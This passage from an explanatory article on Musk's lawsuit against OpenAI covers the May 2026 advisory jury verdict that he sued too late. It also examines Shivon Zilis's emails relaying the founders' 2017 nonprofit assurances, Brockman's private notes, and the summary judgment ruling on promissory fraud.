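The remark did not decide the motion. When the judge summarized OpenAI's evidence that Musk was on notice by 2019, she listed his proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, the term sheet, the draft announcement and Microsoft's public investment, but nothing from Zilis. She found a genuine dispute about when Musk discovered or should have discovered the alleged fraud, and left the question for trial.

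### The verdict

The judge had limited the jury to an advisory role and split the trial into a liability phase and, if necessary, a remedies phase, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages and Altman's removal from the board. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. They had deliberated for two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

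Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding that day. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

The jurors could have reached this result whatever they thought of Zilis. In The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), Eddy said the limitations defense largely overlapped with OpenAI's answer to the claims themselves. In both, she argued that Musk had long known the mission would need billions of dollars and had even pushed for a for-profit company under his own control. Microsoft's lawyers relied on his September 2020 tweet that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and Russell Cohen ended his closing argument for Microsoft by telling jurors to remember it. Musk posted the tweet more than four years before he added Microsoft to the case, so proving what he knew then did not depend on Zilis.

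The verdict also left open whether Altman and Brockman had done anything wrong. Musk seized on this, writing that they had enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it". He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

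Musk needed the judge's permission to appeal at once, because the antitrust and related claims she had set aside for a second phase were unresolved, as were OpenAI's counterclaims. He asked her to allow an interlocutory appeal, one made before the whole case has finished, and OpenAI opposed the request. When The American Lawyer published its interview on 22 May, OpenAI was also waiting for a ruling on its motion to dismiss his remaining claims. The judge had already refused Musk's request to dismiss the counterclaims.

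## Musk's case: both sides used her, and she carried the founders' assurances

Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's founders used Zilis as a go-between as freely as Musk did, and that in September 2017 the founders assured him through her that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Her report of that assurance became part of his fraud claim and helped it survive summary judgment.

### The email of 28 August 2017

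Zilis was in touch with both sides throughout the 2017 talks about a for-profit company. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence posted on the forum LessWrong, includes texts from 13 July in which she asked Brockman how a meeting with Musk had gone. Brockman told her that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Musk was about to ask a potential donor for money, and Zilis offered to help, writing "Will try to work it for ya."

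In late August Brockman asked to talk some things through with Zilis, and Sutskever joined them. Just after midnight on 28 August she emailed Musk a summary, copying Teller. She arranged it as seven unanswered questions and wrote that she was "not advocating for any of this".

The two men's one fixed demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk's control for the first two or three years if power was guaranteed to be shared afterwards, whatever happened to the other founders. They also wanted his control to depend on the hours he put in, because they feared he would otherwise make decisions without knowing enough. They wanted to raise far more than $100 million, since they expected a datacenter alone to cost that much.

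Zilis also gave her own views. She told Musk she disagreed with Brockman's instinct to split the shares equally, and she ended with terms she thought would satisfy the pair. Under those terms, Musk would have nearly full control in return for five to ten hours a week of his time, with some way to overrule him in extreme cases.

Musk answered seven minutes later. "This is very annoying," he wrote. "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough."

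The email is good evidence that she was mediating. She passed on an objection Musk did not want to hear, kept her own opinions separate from the founders', and looked for a compromise. The founders seem to have valued this. A week later she asked Brockman to explain Musk's proposals on shares and board seats, and Brockman referred to "your overrule provision" as an idea still under consideration.

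Sutskever and Brockman also had trouble speaking to Musk directly. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had not raised important concerns "because we were afraid to". The main one was that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Zilis had told Musk a milder version of this concern more than three weeks earlier.

### The two emails of 22 September

Musk replied to the 20 September email within ten minutes, saying he would give no more money until the others had made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Altman wrote back the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

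Zilis then sent Musk two emails on 22 September, which later court papers tend to treat as one. In the first, at 9:50 a.m., she wrote that Brockman and Sutskever "said they would like to continue with the non-profit structure". She added that they knew they would have to guarantee "they won't go off doing something else". She had not yet spoken to Altman, who had asked to talk that afternoon. Musk answered, "Ok."

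At 5:54 p.m. she reported Altman's position: "Great with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it." By her account, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had now heard that the for-profit plan was off, and Altman was glad they had. That would have made the assurance more believable to Musk, because Altman would have had little reason to welcome the announcement if he secretly meant to revive the plan.

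According to the rest of the second email, Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages "childish at times", and planned to step away for ten days to decide how much he wanted to work with them. They thought donors might give hundreds of millions of dollars, but he was sure only of tens of millions.

### Why her report mattered in law

Promissory fraud means making a promise one does not intend to keep in order to get someone to rely on it. Musk therefore had to show that Altman and Brockman promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, that they did not mean it at the time, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money.

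Musk set out the promise in paragraphs 303 to 305 of his May 2025 complaint. Paragraph 303 quotes his ultimatum. Paragraph 304 quotes Altman's reply and alleges that Brockman soon responded in the same way. Paragraph 305 quotes Zilis's evening email, but only for what Altman had told her. Musk alleged that he then gave another $10,275,000, in addition to paying OpenAI's rent.

Her emails mattered more against Brockman than against Altman. Altman had written to Musk directly, but in the published correspondence from the days after the ultimatum, the only assurance from Brockman is the one Zilis passed on. That did not rule out a claim, because in California a person can be liable for a false statement made to someone else if he intended or expected the listener to repeat it to the plaintiff. Brockman knew that Zilis reported to Musk, and she spoke to Brockman within two days of Musk's threat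 to stop paying.

The complaint was much weaker on intent. Its main quotation from Brockman came from a November 2015 email, written before OpenAI's launch. In it, he hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and called this the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk's lawyers called that close to an admission that the nonprofit was a hook for donors. But Brockman could have sincerely wanted neutrality and also thought it would help with recruiting.

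When OpenAI asked for summary judgment in October 2025, its lawyers argued that Zilis's report was second-hand and that the founders' statements were "at best, expressions of present feeling" rather than promises. They cited a case in which a court found that a defendant's statement of being "committed" to a company was too vague to support a fraud claim. They also reminded the judge that, earlier in the case, she had called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified binding promises.

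This objection is serious, and Zilis's wording supports it. Musk had asked for a firm commitment, and she told him what two of the founders would like and that a guarantee was still needed. But Musk had just made his money conditional on their answer. People who tell a donor in that position that they are happy to stay a nonprofit presumably want him to treat it as more than a passing feeling.

### Brockman's notes and the January 2026 ruling

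By January 2026 Musk had better evidence of intent, because OpenAI had to hand over Brockman's private notes. On 6 November 2017, just over six weeks after Zilis's emails, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected that if they converted OpenAI without Musk, Musk would correctly say that "we weren't honest with him in the end".

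In her summary judgment order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers considered these notes alongside the assurances, including those Zilis had relayed. She held that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. She treated the assurances as possible statements of fact about whether the nonprofit would continue, so the "present feeling" argument failed at that stage. OpenAI had also objected that the assurances came after Musk had given most of his money. She answered that their timing affected damages or the deadline for suing but did not prevent a claim.

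The two sides also disputed whether Musk had relied on the founders' assurances. He had testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", which counts against his claim that he believed what he was told. But he kept paying OpenAI's rent, including just under $10 million after he left the board. The judge thought a jury should decide whether the reassurances had persuaded him.

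Her ruling meant only that the fraud claim could go to trial. At that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk, and she did not find that Brockman had lied. (The jury never decided the point either, since the fraud claims were gone by then.)

The order wrongly places Zilis on the board in 2017 and makes the assurance look firmer and more formal than it was. It describes Brockman as assuring Musk "via email to Shivon Zilis", but Zilis wrote the email to Musk. The words it quotes as Brockman's are her summary of what he and Sutskever had told her. The order also leaves out her next sentence, about the guarantee.

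Musk's lawyers do not seem to have relied on Zilis's deposition at this stage. MLex's *Musk argues Microsoft, OpenAI can't avoid US suit over recapitalization* confirms that they opposed both summary judgment motions. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces three passages that are almost certainly from that opposition, because the exhibit numbers match those in the ruling. The passages cite Musk's deposition and Brockman's notes, but not Zilis's deposition. Musk's lawyers may have quoted her elsewhere in the filing, but her emails were more useful for this argument than anything she could remember eight years later.

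### What the notes leave open

OpenAI published longer extracts from the notes on 16 January, the day after the ruling. OpenAI chose what to print, as Musk's lawyers had, but the longer extracts make the "lie" passage look less like a confession.

According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October what Musk would accept as a commitment. He wanted two more board seats, a promise not to leave for a time, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they did leave. They considered these terms but never accepted them. On this account, Brockman was explaining in November why he could not honestly give the guarantee that Zilis had mentioned on 22 September. That fits the wording of the passage better than Musk's reading does, because Brockman may have been deciding not to make the statement when he wrote that it would be a lie.

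The line about not having been honest "in the end" is harder for OpenAI to explain. Brockman expected Musk to complain that the others had hidden that they still wanted a for-profit company, and he thought the complaint would be fair. OpenAI answers that the founders shared their thinking with Musk "and his key staff", most obviously Zilis. Brockman's notes record her asking him, "how are you gonna raise the billions in the non-profit?" She evidently knew that the nonprofit's future was in doubt, but the note does not show whether he told her that he and Sutskever wanted the b-corp.

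Timing is a further problem for Musk. Promissory fraud depends on what the speaker intended when he made the promise, so changing his mind six weeks later does not make it fraud. Altman's position appears to have changed. In September he was "great with" the nonprofit, but in November he told the other two that if they would not be happy with it, "let's figure out the b-corp". He described his views as weakly held.

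It is also doubtful that Musk wanted a permanent nonprofit. According to notes of a September 2017 call, he discussed how to "transition from non-profit to something" that would be a company but essentially philanthropic. OpenAI says in a timeline of the talks that he set up a public benefit corporation that month. OpenAI also says Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in October that Musk might still agree to a b-corp, though not for six to nine months. If she did, Musk had not relied on the nonprofit lasting forever. OpenAI cites no document for that conversation, and reports of her testimony do not mention it.

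Both sides were therefore selective about which of her messages they relied on. OpenAI's lawyers dismissed her September report as second-hand, while the company relied on what she said in October. Musk needed her to have relayed the founders' assurances faithfully, but his case was easier to make if she had not also relayed their doubts.

### Altman's messages and her own defense

OpenAI's leaders kept using Zilis as a go-between long after 2017. Altman passed on to her the angry "bait and switch" text Musk sent him in October 2022, and in February 2023 he asked her advice about praising Musk on Twitter. He already knew about the twins by then, and he asked for her help partly because she was close to Musk.

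OpenAI has more or less acknowledged this. It wrote in a January 2026 post that Zilis joined the board and "helped us navigate Elon's moods" when he lashed out. Four months later, its lawyers presented her closeness to Musk as a reason to distrust her. Jurors could accept both points, but the first makes it difficult to argue that she infiltrated OpenAI for him.

Zilis similarly told the jury that she was "aiding and facilitating communication between the principal parties" while the founders weighed their for-profit options in 2017, according to TechYes' *Musk Altman trial Shivon Zilis testimony* (2026). Part of her role was telling Altman when Musk was "in a good headspace" for a conversation. The article says this detail may have helped OpenAI by supporting Brockman's testimony the day before that he had once feared Musk would physically attack him. It also ranks her notes from the 2017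 talks as the most important evidence in the trial, ahead of Brockman's diary. That ranking is defensible, since she wrote the notes before anyone was suing and for a reader who needed to know what the others wanted.

Zilis described her purpose as keeping Musk aligned with the other three founders, Luciano-Adams reported. She explained her February 2018 question about staying close to OpenAI the same way, saying she was asking whether "in his heart of hearts, he wanted to continue". She said her loyalty was to the best outcome of AI for humanity. That was close to OpenAI's own mission, so she could say that helping either side served the same end. But it gave her no rule for what to do when the two sides' interests diverged, as they did once Musk planned to hire OpenAI's people.

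The open use of a go-between also proves less than Musk's side needed. Altman knew that Zilis talked to Musk and wanted her to, but he did not necessarily know what she said. She copied Teller on her August and September 2017 emails to Musk, but none of OpenAI's other founders. Altman may have wanted Musk to hear that he had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever, or he may have been confiding in her. Either way, she told Musk that the founders he was negotiating with were divided.

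The February 2018 texts raise the same difficulty. Altman's willingness to use her as a go-between could extend to news of a funding round, but hardly to her suggestion that Musk might be able to hire Sutskever. No public evidence shows that Altman knew about that suggestion when he invited her onto the board two years later.
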